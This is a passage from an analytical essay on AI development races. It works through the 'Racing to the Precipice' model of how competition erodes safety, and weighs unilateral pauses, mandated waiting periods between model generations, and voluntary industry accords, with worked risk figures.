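Someone could accept all the factual premises and still reject the last premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that anyone who keeps doing it needs a very good reason. If causing deaths is ten times as bad as failing to prevent them, racing with even odds of winning is three times as bad as staying out, because we would be responsible for half the launches. But whether we were responsible might matter little to the people killed in the rival's catastrophe.

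### How a race wears away caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety developers would give up to win. Each of *n* teams has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

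Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how able any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

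*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level, no team can do better by changing its safety alone. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety.

The next table uses the paper's formulas to give the probability of disaster when *µ* is 1. At that value, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in ability by taking no precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
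|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' abilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak takes more risk to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. When everyone's ability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, its safety level is only 0.3, which means a 70% risk. If the leader were any safer, the second team could win by taking more risk than the leader, and would want to. At half the enmity, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6.

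Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They also see some value in secrecy, but warn that it can damage the trust people need to reach agreements. Inspectors might partly avoid this problem by reporting a company's precautions without telling its rivals how close it is to superintelligence.

The percentages depend heavily on *µ*. If ability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can lower the risk. With *µ* at 5, enmity at one half, and teams that know only their own ability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against more competitors. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while research makes AI safer, so it is better evidence about what makes a race dangerous than about how dangerous the current race is.

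### Who gains from winning?

A patient who needs a cure has little reason to care which company finds it, so her enmity is close to zero. But a company that comes second may lose money, fame and influence. Suppose its managers value a rival's success half as much as their own, and the rival would launch at a 10% risk. Letting the rival win is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to them, so they would rather win themselves at any risk below 55%. If their own risk were close to 55%, the patient would much prefer that the rival launch at 10%.

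The managers may think this way because they sincerely believe a rival would misuse superintelligence, not because they are greedy. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a fear many people share. If a rival's victory would be terrible for everyone, the public should accept more risk too, but a developer is badly placed to judge this about its own competitors.

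Age can have a similar effect. Suppose the leader is in the same position as the 85-year-old woman in the earlier example, who would become young again after a successful launch. If the risk is now 20%, she gains from waiting a year only if that lowers the risk by about seven percentage points. For the population as a whole, the threshold is only 0.6 points under the corrected version of the simplest calculation. If a year's research would lower the risk by five points, waiting would be much better for most people but worse for her. She might not put her own survival first, but it would be safer to agree on a limit before anyone knows who will be in charge.

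### Stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander recently started an argument about what careful companies should do by criticising a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). He would most like everyone, including governments, to pause together. Failing that, he would like the companies most concerned about alignment to arrange a pause among themselves (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

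He also wants to keep another plan available, as Buterin (2026) explains in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful competitors caught up. Buterin objects that this is effectively the same as openly trying to dominate the world's AI, since in both plans "the good guys" accelerate to get there first. Any competitor can claim to be the good guys. But a developer that already has a lead can still do some good by using it to work on safety, whatever its reasons for racing.

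In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop making its models more capable, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite other companies to join the pause. The company would resume if none joined.

In the example with even odds and no hurrying, racing gives a total risk of 15%. Suppose the risk would fall to 5% if the company paused and its rival did too. If the rival kept going, stopping for good would leave the risk at 20%. A company that soon resumed might instead have a 40% chance of winning, for a total risk of 16%. Stopping for good is therefore worthwhile only if the rival has more than a one in three chance of following, but a pause that ends if the rival doesn't follow is worthwhile if that chance is more than about one in 11.

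Irving admits that the condition is hard to use. Companies would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, and companies rarely make such promises. A rival that had slowed down only a little might say it had joined.

### Rules for one country or for all

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

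How much time a slowdown can gain depends on who joins it. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, companies in its country are six months ahead of foreign ones, and a worldwide agreement would last five years. Suppose also that the extinction risk starts at 10%.

| Who slows down | Time gained | Risk at launch if research removes a tenth a year | If it removes half a year |
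|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company | 3 months | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Every company in one country | 6 months | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Every company in the world | 5 years | 5.9% | 0.3% |

If safety research speeds up once AGI exists, as Bostrom expects, a short lead is worth more. Research that removed risk at 70% a year would cut it to 7.4% in three months. But in this example, getting the risk below 2% would take both the worldwide agreement and fast research. That agreement would be the hardest to reach and to check, and the pause could backfire in the ways Bostrom lists.

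Amodei's November essay proposes a rule that a national government could adopt first. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The rule would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei also wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

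Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors, and reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström harshly criticizes the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calculating that six more generations of models would add only 84 days. He objects that Amodei won't wait longer unless his rivals do, and thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Häggström judges the company by the total risk, whereas Amodei would reply that a longer wait might just give someone else the lead.

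Even the longer wait might not gain much time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The 60-day rule delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day rule by 37. The delays were short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. By the simplest calculation, 126 days of natural deaths are equivalent to about 0.26 percentage points of extinction risk. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the extra 126 days would remove about 0.7 percentage points. The 60-day rule would then be well worth having, but the total risk would still be more than 19%.

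David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his reasoning that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while firms that make many small, specialised models can't. This is a good reason to exempt small models that pose little danger, but it is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would apply only to models much more capable than existing ones. In the race model, having fewer competitors usually makes disaster less likely, so a rule could serve Anthropic's interests and still lower the risk. However, the reduced competition might also raise prices for the public and give a few companies more power.

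So far, the US government has preferred voluntary promises. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Promises like these do little to end a race, because a company that expects its rivals to break them still has the same reason to hurry.

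Some company leaders now want more than that. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed UK prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

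None of these proposals or commitments sets a numerical limit on the risk. Amodei's figures are lengths of time, and a company could wait the full 90 days and then proceed despite a 20% risk of extinction. He would let the government block training runs and releases that were too dangerous, but officials would still have to decide how much risk to allow. They would need a limit on the total risk, because in a close race every company might be able to show that its own marginal risk was zero.
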